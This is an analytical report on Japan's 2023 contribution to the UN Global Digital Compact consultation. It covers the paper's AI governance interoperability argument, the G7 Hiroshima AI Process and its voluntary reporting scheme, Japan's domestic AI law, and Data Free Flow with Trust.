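# Japan's 2023 submission to the UN Global Digital Compact consultation

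## The consultation and the paper Japan sent

*Contribution of Japan for the Global Digital Compact* is a paper of about 750 words that the Japanese government sent to the United Nations in 2023. The UN was then collecting views on a Global Digital Compact (GDC), an agreement on digital cooperation that its member states adopted in September 2024. Japan mainly asked that the compact build on existing work by governments, companies and international bodies, and that people outside government continue to help make policy for the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). On AI, Japan relied mostly on principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted in 2019 and on new work in the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies that Japan chaired that year.

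The paper has a short introduction followed by three sections: "Connect all people", "Regulation of AI" and "Avoid internet fragmentation". It is undated and does not name a ministry.

### Where the compact came from

The idea for the Global Digital Compact came from the Secretary-General's office rather than from member states, which is unusual for a UN agreement. Komaitis noted this in *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), a report for the Australian domain-name administrator that reviewed the written submissions. In 2020 member states had marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration that promised better digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres followed it in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, whose more than 90 recommendations included a compact to "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". The UN's instructions to contributors,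 *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), gave September 2023 as the date of the Summit of the Future, where states were to agree the text, but the summit was postponed by a year.

The FOC Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) describes the GDC as a non-binding process with political clout. The network advises the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Governments such as Japan's had no treaty obligation to fear from the compact, but they had reason to care about its wording because diplomats quote texts of this kind in later negotiations.

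Preparation ran on two tracks. In the first, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy) invited written input from anyone. Komaitis dates this call from June 2022 to April 2023, but it probably opened a little earlier. The consultancy Access Partnership dated the call's publication to 10 May in *UN Envoy on Technology opens consultation on Global Digital Compact*, and the UN's list, *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, includes one paper marked May 2022. The deadline was 30 April 2023.

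The other track consisted of talks between states. The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda took charge of these talks in October 2022 and held a series of "deep dives" between March and June 2023, including one on AI and other emerging technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's in October 2023, and negotiation of a draft began only in April 2024.

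Japan would have a seat in those negotiations whether or not it wrote to the Tech Envoy, so its paper was optional. It was an early statement of preferences, not a negotiating position. Most states sent no paper of their own. The United Nations list names thirteen national governments that did, including four of the G7 (France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Other contributors included the LEGO Group and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The list also has a second entry with "Japan" in its title, from the Japan Network Information Center and the Asia Pacific Network Information Centre, which allocate internet addresses in Japan and across the region respectively. Their paper is a statement from the internet's technical community and does not represent the Japanese government's position.

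### The multi-stakeholder approach

In its introduction, Japan describes the "multi-stakeholder approach" as a core value in digital and internet policy, and it repeats the phrase in the sections on AI and internet fragmentation. Under this approach, companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part in making policy alongside governments. It is usually contrasted with a multilateral approach, in which states decide among themselves and others can only lobby or observe.

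The UN's main venue for this approach is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting on internet policy that is open to all these groups. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers from Japan and the other G7 members called it "the leading multistakeholder forum for Internet policy discussions". Japan was to host the next IGF in Kyoto in October 2023.

The phrase was disputed that year. In May, Guterres set out a vision for the compact in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), and suggested a new Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on it. The FOC Advisory Network objected that the brief treated the multi-stakeholder model as if it did not exist, and that the Tech Envoy was counting the engineers who keep the internet running as "civil society" instead of as a separate group. The first complaint is overstated, since Guterres wrote of an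 urgent need for multi-stakeholder cooperation, and Digital Watch lists stronger multi-stakeholder governance of the internet among the brief's objectives. The real disagreement was over who would convene the discussion and who would count as a separate party to it.

Japan's wording alone does little to distinguish its position from those of many other contributors. Komaitis counted 51 submissions that used the word "multistakeholder" and 26 that referred explicitly to the IGF. In a September 2023 letter summarizing the consultations, the Swedish and Rwandan ambassadors reported broad consensus that the IGF should keep a key role (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*).

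### Three themes out of seven

The UN's instructions gave contributors seven themes, taken from *Our Common Agenda*. The online form worded some of them slightly differently, as shown in *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* (2022), which reproduces the form with answers from the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital.

| Theme in the UN's instructions, March 2023 | Theme on the form, October 2022 | Japan's heading |
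| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect all people to the internet, including all schools | Connect all to the internet, including all schools | Connect all people |
| Avoid internet fragmentation | Avoid internet fragmentation | Avoid internet fragmentation |
| Protect data | Protect data | none |
| Apply human rights online | Apply human rights online | none |
| Introduce accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content | Accountability for discrimination and misleading content | none |
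| Promote regulation of artificial intelligence | Regulation of artificial intelligence | Regulation of AI |
| Digital commons as a global public good | Digital commons as a global public good | none |

The heading "Regulation of AI" is therefore the UN's, with one word abbreviated, so it isn't evidence that Japan wanted AI regulated. Contributors could put anything under it. Global Partners Digital used the same heading to ask for legal obligations and for bans on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Under the heading, Japan never uses the noun "regulation" again. It uses "governance" four times, and uses "regulatory" and "non-regulatory" only to describe the two directions that other people's policies were taking.

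Japan left out four themes. The United Nations had told contributors that they could address every theme, a few, or only one, and most were selective. By Komaitis's count, only 25 of the 178 submissions (one of them a duplicate) covered all the issues, so silence on a theme proves little about what a contributor thought of it. The comparison is loose, because the 178 include trade associations and single-issue charities that had obvious reasons to stick to their subject, while a government has a policy on nearly everything. Still, Japan did not ignore the missing themes altogether. Its section on connectivity mentions personal data and human rights as conditions that the expansion of internet access should meet.

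The UN had also asked for each answer in two parts, core principles and then commitments to bring them about. Japan instead wrote short paragraphs of the form "Japan believes" and "Japan supports", with few promises that anyone could check later. The most concrete promise was to host the Kyoto IGF.

### Connectivity and the open internet

The section on connecting people starts with the digital divide, the gap between those who have usable internet access and those who do not. Japan proposes "secure and resilient digital infrastructure" as the remedy and gives security as much attention as access. It says countries should learn about network security, data protection and the resilience of cloud services as well as the benefits of being online, and that richer states should coordinate their help to developing countries, including cybersecurity training. Japan says it already gives such help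 through partnerships with companies, international organisations and development agencies. It adds that people of all ages and backgrounds need basic digital skills.

Much of this wording comes from G7 texts. The sentence on digital skills repeats one from the G7 ministers' declaration of 30 April 2023 almost word for word, with "Japan believes" in place of "We recognise". A sentence on helping other countries to widen access "under principles of equity, universality and affordability" matches one in the leaders' communiqué of 20 May, collected in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). Japan chaired both meetings, so it was reusing wording it had helped negotiate.

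Japan went further than its G7 partners on one point, its support for Open RAN. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network, mainly antennas and base stations, that connects phones to the operator's central systems. Operators have traditionally bought most of it from a single supplier, because different makers' components often do not work together. Open RAN sets common interfaces between the components, so operators can mix suppliers and depend less on any one of them. The G7 leaders noted only that they had "exchanged views" on open architectures and would keep discussing the market in a technology-neutral way. Japan told the UN that Open RAN "will contribute to secure, reasonable construction of network infrastructure". This endorsement reads more as Japanese industrial and security policy than as a principle for a global compact.

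The last section concerns internet fragmentation, the splitting of the global internet into parts that do not fully connect or that work under incompatible rules. Japan commits to "one global, unfragmented Internet" and opposes "excessive government intervention such as Internet shutdowns and network restrictions". This wording allows for some intervention, but Japan does not say what counts as excessive.

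The tone is also milder than the G7's. In April, G7 ministers had condemned government-imposed shutdowns and resolved to tackle "digital authoritarianism". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications told Japanese readers in *ICT 国際戦略の推進* (2023), part of its annual white paper, that the G7 would jointly counter shutdowns by authoritarian states. Japan kept the objection to shutdowns in its UN paper but dropped the reference to authoritarians, which makes sense because many of the governments in question are UN members.

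### When Japan wrote it

Japan's paper is second from last on the United Nations list, labelled "April 2023", but its contents do not fit that month. Japan wrote that the G7 had "launched" the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images). According to the G7's own documents, the launch was in May.

The digital ministers' declaration, issued at the end of their meeting on 30 April, mentions only plans for "future G7 discussions on generative AI" and does not name the Hiroshima AI Process. On 15 May Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told Japanese media that the leaders would launch a process of that name, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year"*. The name first appears in a summit text in the Japanese summary of the leaders' working lunch on 19 May,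 in the Cabinet Office of Japan's collection. In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders were still instructing their ministers to "establish" the process. Officials were due to hold their first meeting on 30 May, according to the Reuters report *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (Komiya, 2023). *Hiroshima AI Process*, the initiative's website run by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also dates the launch to May 2023.

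The sentence that Japan's paper shares with the communiqué of 20 May is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The wording may be older, since the leaders wrote that they "restate" the commitment, and Japan, as chair, would have had drafts of the communiqué before anyone else.

The UN's date label does not reliably show when a text arrived. The Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, a civil-society group, filled in the form on 29 April 2023, learned that its answers had never reached the UN, and sent them again on 19 May. On 16 June, the Tech Envoy's office confirmed that the contribution was online in an email with the subject line *Update on our input to the Global Digital Compact submitted last April* (2023). This contribution, too, is listed as April 2023.

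Most likely, Japan finished the text on or after 19 May, or sent a revised version to replace one it had filed on time. Someone may have written "launched" in April in anticipation of the summit, but then Japan would have been telling the UN that the G7 had done something its leaders had not yet agreed to do. The paper cannot be much later than the summer, because it refers to the October IGF in Kyoto as a future event and to the Hiroshima AI Process as still "expected to examine" its subject.

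"2023" is therefore a safer date to cite than "April 2023". The paper is not a record of what Japan thought about AI before the Hiroshima summit. Japan may also have been able to read Guterres's policy brief, which was public by 24 May, before sending the paper. The paper does not mention the brief, so it is unclear whether Japan's request that the compact avoid duplicating existing work was a response to the forum Guterres had proposed.

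## Japan's case on AI: existing principles, compatible rules and the G7

In five short paragraphs on AI, Japan argues that governments have already agreed on principles, that their rules can differ if they are compatible, and that the G7 has started work on generative AI and will share what it learns.

### The OECD principles as a foundation

The Government of Japan begins its account in 2016, when the G7, which Japan also chaired that year, opened an international discussion of AI principles. The government credits that discussion with leading to the OECD AI Principles of 2019 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The OECD principles are a non-binding statement of what makes AI trustworthy. Governments agreed that AI should benefit people, respect human rights, work safely and be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and that someone should be accountable when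 it fails. GPAI, which began in 2020, brings governments and outside experts together on practical projects.

Japan calls the OECD principles a "robust and reliable foundation" for developing and using AI. Most of this passage follows the April 2023 declaration of the G7 digital ministers, but the declaration says only that the principles "provide guidance for trustworthy AI". Japan's wording is a stronger claim, especially at the UN, where most members do not belong to the OECD and had no part in drafting the principles.

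The G7 ministers offered a limited answer to that problem in the action plan attached to their declaration, where they said they would encourage developing and emerging economies "to adopt and implement the OECD AI Principles". Other countries could therefore join by accepting a finished text. The OECD revised the principles in 2024 to take account of generative AI.

Principles this broad leave a practical question open. Two governments can both endorse transparency and safety and then write very different rules.

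### What interoperability would do

Japan advocates "AI governance interoperability" and says it proposed and led discussion of the idea as G7 chair. Under this approach, each country would keep its own AI rules but make them understandable to other countries and compatible with theirs. Japan itself says only that interoperability brings "transparency and mutual understanding across different AI governance frameworks".

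The idea suited the G7 in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy belonged to a European Union that was negotiating a binding AI law and Japan had no such law. In their declaration, the ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and counted both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks as "tools for trustworthy AI". They also listed technical standards and assurance techniques, which are ways of checking a system, such as audits. They hoped such tools would let people assess AI systems in different countries on a comparable basis.

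The action plan is mostly about standards and meetings. The ministers committed to raising awareness of technical standards for AI, helping more people take part in writing them, and encouraging companies to adopt them. They planned a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure trustworthiness. They did not promise to accept one another's audits or certificates.

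That omission matters. Suppose a company sells applicant-ranking software in two countries. In Country A, the law requires the company to assess the software's risks before selling it, keep technical records and report serious failures to a regulator, which can fine it. In Country B, voluntary guidance calls for much the same information.

Without coordination, the company does most of this work twice. The two countries may define a "serious failure" differently, so its lawyers keep two logs, and may measure bias against women or older applicants differently, so its engineers run two sets of tests. Shared terms would let the company keep one log, and a shared technical standard would let it use one set of test results in both countries. If the countries also agreed on a common report, the company could describe its safeguards once, and customers in either country could compare it with its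 rivals.

The regulator in Country A would still decide whether the test results were good enough, and it could reject an audit by a firm in Country B. Even with a common vocabulary, it could ban a feature that Country B allows, such as software that judges an applicant's mood from video. Applicants would not gain equal protection either. Someone in Country A could complain to the regulator about a breach of the AI law, while someone in Country B would have to rely on the company following the guidance or on some other law applying.

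The OECD attaches a similar warning to the company reports it collects under the Hiroshima AI Process, telling companies that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

Interoperability of this sort therefore mainly lowers companies' costs, which helps small exporters in particular, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be. The work is also still at an early stage, three years after the G7 plan. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a group of supporting countries, includes in its 2026 action plan a joint study comparing the Hiroshima texts with its members' own frameworks. Singapore and Japan are to map the Hiroshima code of conduct against the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

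### The Hiroshima AI Process since 2023

When Japan wrote to the UN, the Hiroshima AI Process had a mandate but had not yet produced results. The G7 leaders had endorsed the process and the interoperability plan together on 20 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the leaders wanted discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The digital ministers had already suggested topics in April, including copyright, transparency and disinformation. Japan could tell the UN only that the process "would be ready to make contributions to global discussions".

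The main texts followed on 30 October 2023, when the G7 leaders agreed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the guiding principles, in the version ministers adopted that December, apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the voluntary code gives developers more detailed guidance in 11 actions. These include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people to recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards.

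Japan then looked for supporters outside the G7. In May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida welcomed the launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting (Nordot, 2024). Members support the "spirit" of the process and take on no obligations. Japan's communications ministry counted 57 countries and one region as members in October 2025 (*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025). By March 2026 it counted 66 members, along with 38 companies and other organisations in a parallel partners' community (*Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, 2026).

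Italy, which chaired the G7 in 2024, pressed the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes companies' answers without checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the scheme as the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI.

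A second version followed in May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified the form for small firms, added questions on newer technology such as AI agents, and distinguished companies that build models from those that build applications on them or only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to file.

By late November 2026, the OECD's public list held 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Of these reports, 25 were published in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. Sixteen of the first year's participants had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged to use the new form but had no 2026 report on the list, though the OECD accepts reports at any time. The list included no companies based in China.

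The total is a poor measure of how much of the most advanced AI the scheme covers. The participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026, when France chaired the G7, were French, so participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is recruiting.

In its fourth year, then, the process is active and growing, and it has outlasted several changes of G7 chair. It remains voluntary throughout.

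### Who gets a say, and whether companies changed

Critics can fairly object that the G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote the code and then invited everyone else to support it. Participants in the AI session at the Kyoto Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, where Kishida spoke, raised a similar concern. They backed the process but suggested that more countries outside the G7 should take part, according to the IGF (2023) summary.

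Japan has responded with outreach, and the Friends Group now has about a third as many members as the UN, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Vietnam. But its members joined after the G7 had finished the code, so the text is still the G7's. In January 2026, companies from 13 member countries could not file a report. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the OECD accepted reports only from companies in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation. Just over half the group, 34 members including Japan, attended its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo.

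The other defence of working through the G7 is speed. Japan's UN paper, which predates the code, does not make this argument explicitly, but the dates support it. The G7 went from mandate to code in a little over five months, and finished almost six months before UN members began negotiating a draft of the compact. A small group of allies can move that fast partly because the governments most likely to disagree are not members. The code's content also helped, because governments could sign it without changing much at home. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* observes that the code "aligns closely with existing policies in all G7 nations".

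The G7 cannot enforce the code. The World Economic Forum (2025) presents this as a choice, a "third way" based on soft law (non-binding commitments), in which companies show they are responsible by being open. The success of this approach depends on what companies do differently as a result.

The fullest evidence comes from Bogen and colleagues, who read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, civil-society groups and people who had helped design the scheme. They found that preparing a report could help a company clarify who was responsible for what, notice gaps and bring scattered policies together. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers the first 20 reports, several participants similarly said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. These are small changes in conduct, and the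 evidence for them is self-reported by companies that volunteered.

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify, and that most companies did not clearly separate safeguards already in use from planned ones. Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions on the form asked only whether an organisation did something. The companies also strongly opposed ranking the reports, saying it would penalise honesty. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, so the study's praise is easier to discount than its criticism.

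Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, are blunter, calling the scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They studied what 200 of the world's largest listed companies said publicly about AI risks in early 2026. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The study left out unlisted developers and did not test the Hiroshima code, but it suggests that companies were not generally open about the gravest risks.

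Saeri and colleagues also cite a case in which compulsory reporting changed behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. None of these studies of the Hiroshima scheme compares companies before and after they joined, or compares them with similar companies that stayed out. There is some evidence that the process improved internal coordination, but these studies give none that it led a company to delay, change or withdraw an AI system.

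### Light regulation at home

Japan was recommending abroad roughly what it practised at home. In April 2023 a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party published an AI white paper that treated the new generation of models chiefly as an economic opportunity and called for a national strategy to exploit it. Interoperability would appeal to a government with that outlook because Japanese companies could sell into stricter markets without Japan having to copy the stricter laws. This reason fits Japan's policy, although Japan does not give it in its UN paper.

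The AI law Japan enacted in May 2025 took the same approach. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use. It lets the government investigate AI providers and give them guidance, but it carries no penalties. On 23 December, the Cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Cabinet also planned more staff for the Japan AI Safety Institute, the government body that assesses AI safety, as Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported.

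The government revised the plan after about six months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the June draft to fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks and to powerful new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Cabinet adopted the final version, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), on 14 July. The plan kept the "AI-friendly" ambition and added a promise of "responsible agile governance", which combines legal measures with technical controls and better management inside organisations. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said on 10 July that the government would review the AI law so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI itself.

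That review went well beyond guidance. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). An outline from nine days earlier also covered models that terrorists could misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), providers would have to report to the state, the law would cover foreign companies, and penalties would apply only to providers that failed to report or disobeyed an order.

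The bill has yet to reach parliament. If it passes, Japan will have binding rules for the most capable AI, and "light regulation" will describe only part of its policy. This would be consistent with Japan's argument to the UN about interoperability, which assumed that some countries would legislate. But the bill is evidence against reading the 2023 paper as a principled objection to AI law. The government is still trying to remove obstacles to most uses of AI. In late November it also began discussing which existing regulations hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

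## Data Free Flow with Trust, which the paper leaves out

The phrase "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT) does not appear in Japan's paper. DFFT is Japan's 2019 proposal that data should cross borders freely where people can trust that it will stay private, secure and otherwise protected. It would have fitted most naturally under "Protect data", one of the four UN themes that Japan did not answer. The Government of Japan gives no reason for leaving DFFT out.

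Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) was prominent in the G7 texts that Japan borrowed from. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of April 2023 covered it first, before infrastructure, internet governance and AI, but Japan took nothing recognisable from that part.

Japan did raise DFFT elsewhere in the same UN process. On 30 January 2023, at the first informal consultation between states on the compact, Japan's deputy ambassador to the UN argued that DFFT and free expression online promote economic growth, jobs, development, democracy and human rights (Yamanaka, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMANAKA Osamu, Deputy Permanent Representative of Japan*). The speech did not mention AI.

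That November, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) asked governments about data and development, including in the context of the compact. Japan (2023) mostly discussed DFFT in reply, giving its history, a definition and the paragraph on it from the G7 leaders' Hiroshima communiqué. DFFT's absence from the earlier submission therefore does not show that Japan had lost interest in it or was keeping it away from the UN.

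### What Japan proposed

DFFT is a response to laws that restrict where data can go. Some governments require companies to store certain data inside the country, a practice known as data localisation, and some also forbid companies to send it abroad. The OECD counted 92 such measures in 39 countries in 2021, and two-thirds of them both required local storage and banned transfer.

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019. He was speaking of non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines. By 2023 the G7 ministers were also applying the idea to personal data, which is much harder because governments disagree more about privacy than about machine readings.

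In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed the concept at their Osaka summit. Abe also launched the "Osaka Track", a process for writing international rules on data, mainly through World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce. Researchers at George Mason and Kyushu universities traced this history in *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), using interviews with Japanese officials, business leaders and lawyers. Keita Nishiyama, a former trade ministry official whom they call the concept's de facto architect, told them that Japan had hoped for a platform that both the United States and China could accept.

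The researchers found that Japan gave up that hope and turned instead to the G7 after the pandemic, worsening relations between the United States and China, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The G7 agreed on a roadmap for DFFT in 2021 and an action plan in 2022. By April 2023, G7 ministers were writing about trust alongside countering "the influence of authoritarian approaches".

"Trust" is meant to cover privacy, data protection, security and intellectual property. The G7 ministers said that governments and companies could build it through laws, voluntary frameworks, standards and technology. They also welcomed an OECD declaration on the safeguards that apply when police and intelligence agencies obtain personal data from companies, since a foreign customer may fear a supplier's government more than the supplier. The G7 leaders added that governments must keep their ability to protect the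 "legitimate public interest", which leaves each government plenty of room to decide when to hold data back.

### The arrangement of April 2023 and its results

After four years of declarations, the G7 ministers agreed in April 2023 to set up an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), a standing body in which governments and outside experts would work on data transfers. The leaders endorsed it in Hiroshima. Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister, explained the reasoning in a later essay, *Data Free Flow with Trust*. He wrote that global agreement on data rules looked impossible in the short term and that treaties alone could not keep up with the technology. He also wrote that a forum of governments would not be enough, because much of the expertise was in companies and universities.

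The IAP became part of the OECD. An OECD meeting approved it in December 2023, according to slides from Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026). Working groups of officials and specialists, together called the DFFT Expert Community, carry out projects and report to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. One slide dates the Expert Community to December 2024, probably by mistake. Kono's essay points to December 2023, and in August 2024 a Japanese advisory committee was already discussing projects in progress.

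By March 2026 the Expert Community had four main projects:

- mapping national rules on data transfers, so that companies can find them and governments can see where they overlap
- collecting examples of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the records behind it
- studying how data protection rules obstruct international payments
- comparing countries' rules on the use of health data across borders

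The Digital Agency expected to add a fifth, on whether companies can rely on data passed along international supply chains.

Japan has also pursued Data Free Flow with Trust in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved a Japanese package of projects, including one on data governance in AI development. Over the next year the participants built a prototype system that gathers ASEAN members' laws and guidelines in one place, and tested the idea with companies. Tan (2025), in a policy brief addressed to the G7, recommends this kind of approach, using existing regional frameworks while wider multilateral agreement is difficult.

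These are modest results for a body that the G7 set up to make DFFT operational. A company that can look up ten countries' rules in one database saves on legal fees, but it must still comply with all ten sets of rules. The Digital Agency lists studies, workshops and a prototype, but no case in which a government changed a rule because of the work.

### The connection with AI

AI depends on data that crosses borders at several points. A developer may collect training text from dozens of countries and process it on rented computers in another. Once the system is on sale, customers' questions, which may contain personal or commercial secrets, are sent to wherever the company runs the model. A data localisation law can interrupt any of these steps.

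Kono made the connection publicly in October 2023, when he said on a panel at the Kyoto Internet Governance Forum that generative AI needs larger data sets for training and that the rules governing such data were badly fragmented. The transcript, IGF's *Understanding ‘Data Free Flow with Trust’ (DFFT)* (2023), also records his example of federated learning, a way to train a medical AI system without gathering patients' records in one place. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, which the developer then combines.

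At least one senior official linked DFFT to AI that year, but the link was not yet a regular part of Japan's case. Yamanaka had not made it in January, the G7 ministers did not mention AI in their main paragraphs on DFFT, and Japan left it out of its answer to the CSTD a month after Kyoto. It became standard later. In June 2025 the G7 leaders included DFFT in a statement on AI and prosperity, and that December their ministers agreed to promote AI that DFFT makes possible.

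DFFT also resembles AI governance interoperability, the approach Japan did recommend to the UN, in its method. This is an interpretation, as Japan's paper does not make the comparison. In both cases Japan accepts that national laws will differ and looks for ways to connect them. Kono told the Kyoto audience that differences over privacy were almost "theological" and that countries should start practical projects to let data move even if they never agreed on how to regulate it. The G7 ministers likewise wanted to build on what existing data rules had in common, "to foster future interoperability".

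The likeness fits the OECD projects well but Japan's trade policy less well. Japan and its G7 partners have also written bans on data localisation into trade agreements, which limit the laws that signatories can pass. In 2023, for example, Japan and the European Union agreed to remove requirements to store data or install facilities locally. Japan has been more willing to seek firm international commitments on data than its language about AI suggests.

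### Who benefits when data moves

Many developing countries wanted something else from the compact. At a consultation between states on 29 February 2024, the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called for international rules on data governance and protection that reflect every country's interests. Nigeria and Nepal made similar requests. Colombia wanted the benefits from data to be distributed fairly, and Bangladesh proposed a way to compensate individuals who contribute it. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists the United States as supporting trusted cross-border data flows. Japan appears only under AI in the summary, which is not exhaustive.

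The G77 and China also asked for cooperation to enable data flows, provided that the flows served development and did not create monopolies. The concern was who would profit from the data. Junhua Li, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs, told the Kyoto panel that policymakers in developing countries feared becoming suppliers of raw data to businesses elsewhere, while their own governments and firms lost access to it.

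Leonida Mutuku, an AI researcher at the Local Development Research Institute, gave the panel an example. Developers want text in languages that AI systems handle badly, but the systems may mistranslate that text or miss its context if speakers of those languages don't help process it. Mutuku wanted data to flow in both directions, with credit and some return for the people who supply it.

Japan responded by offering participation. Kono said that the new arrangement should be open to every country, not only members of the G7 or G20, and the ASEAN projects are a real attempt to act on that. Digital Watch's *Opportunities of Cross-Border Data Flow-DFFT for Development* (2023) reports that participants at another Kyoto session suggested building DFFT into development aid and giving developing countries a stronger voice. But joining a working group does not settle who gets paid. The IAP also reports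 to an OECD committee, and most developing countries are not OECD members.

The George Mason and Kyushu researchers go further and argue that DFFT threatens human rights and democracy. Their case rests mainly on the trade agreements. If a country promises not to restrict outgoing data, it loses the power to make foreign companies share the proceeds, or to let a community own its data collectively. They mention the Maasai in Tanzania and the Māori in New Zealand, who are developing their own rules for data about their people and land. In their view, DFFT protects individual privacy but does not provide for these collective rights, and it strengthens the large companies that already hold the most data.

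The argument about lost bargaining power is persuasive. The evidence for wider damage is weaker, because the researchers studied how officials developed the policy and did not measure what happened to firms or communities after an agreement took effect.

Japan has not answered this study directly, but its general position on rights was already public. The day after Yamanaka spoke, an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its advice in the *Report of the Expert Group on Data Free Flow with Trust* (2023). The group denied that DFFT trades off social values such as privacy and free expression against one another, and said that global data governance should reflect each country's position. It recommended that governments "strategically avoid conflicts" over ideology and work on practical results.

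This is a reasonable way to bring officials from different systems together, but the claim that there is no trade-off is too strong. A Digital Agency working group nearly conceded this in March 2026, when it warned that insisting on zero risk could discourage cross-border transfers and advised keeping risk at a socially acceptable level. Neither group's argument resolves the separate problem of collective ownership.

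### What the compact says about data flows

States clashed over data flows, among other issues, during the negotiations, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The drafts moved away from a single international system. In an early revision, reproduced by Digital Watch, the heading of the data objective included the phrase "responsible and equitable international data governance". By the second revision, dated 26 June 2024, negotiators had removed "international" and added "interoperable". The final heading refers to "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches". This wording is closer to Japan's thinking than to the G77's request for international rules, although the drafts do not show which governments pressed for the change.

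In the adopted compact, states recognise that secure and trusted cross-border data flows can bring social, economic and development benefits. They commit to consult further on how to make such flows easier "with trust". They do not promise free data flows or set international rules for them.

They passed the harder questions to a new working group under the CSTD. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the group has 27 states and 27 members from outside government. The compact suggests four subjects for the group's recommendations: basic principles, interoperability between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe and trusted flows. The agenda therefore includes both developing countries' main demand and Japan's.

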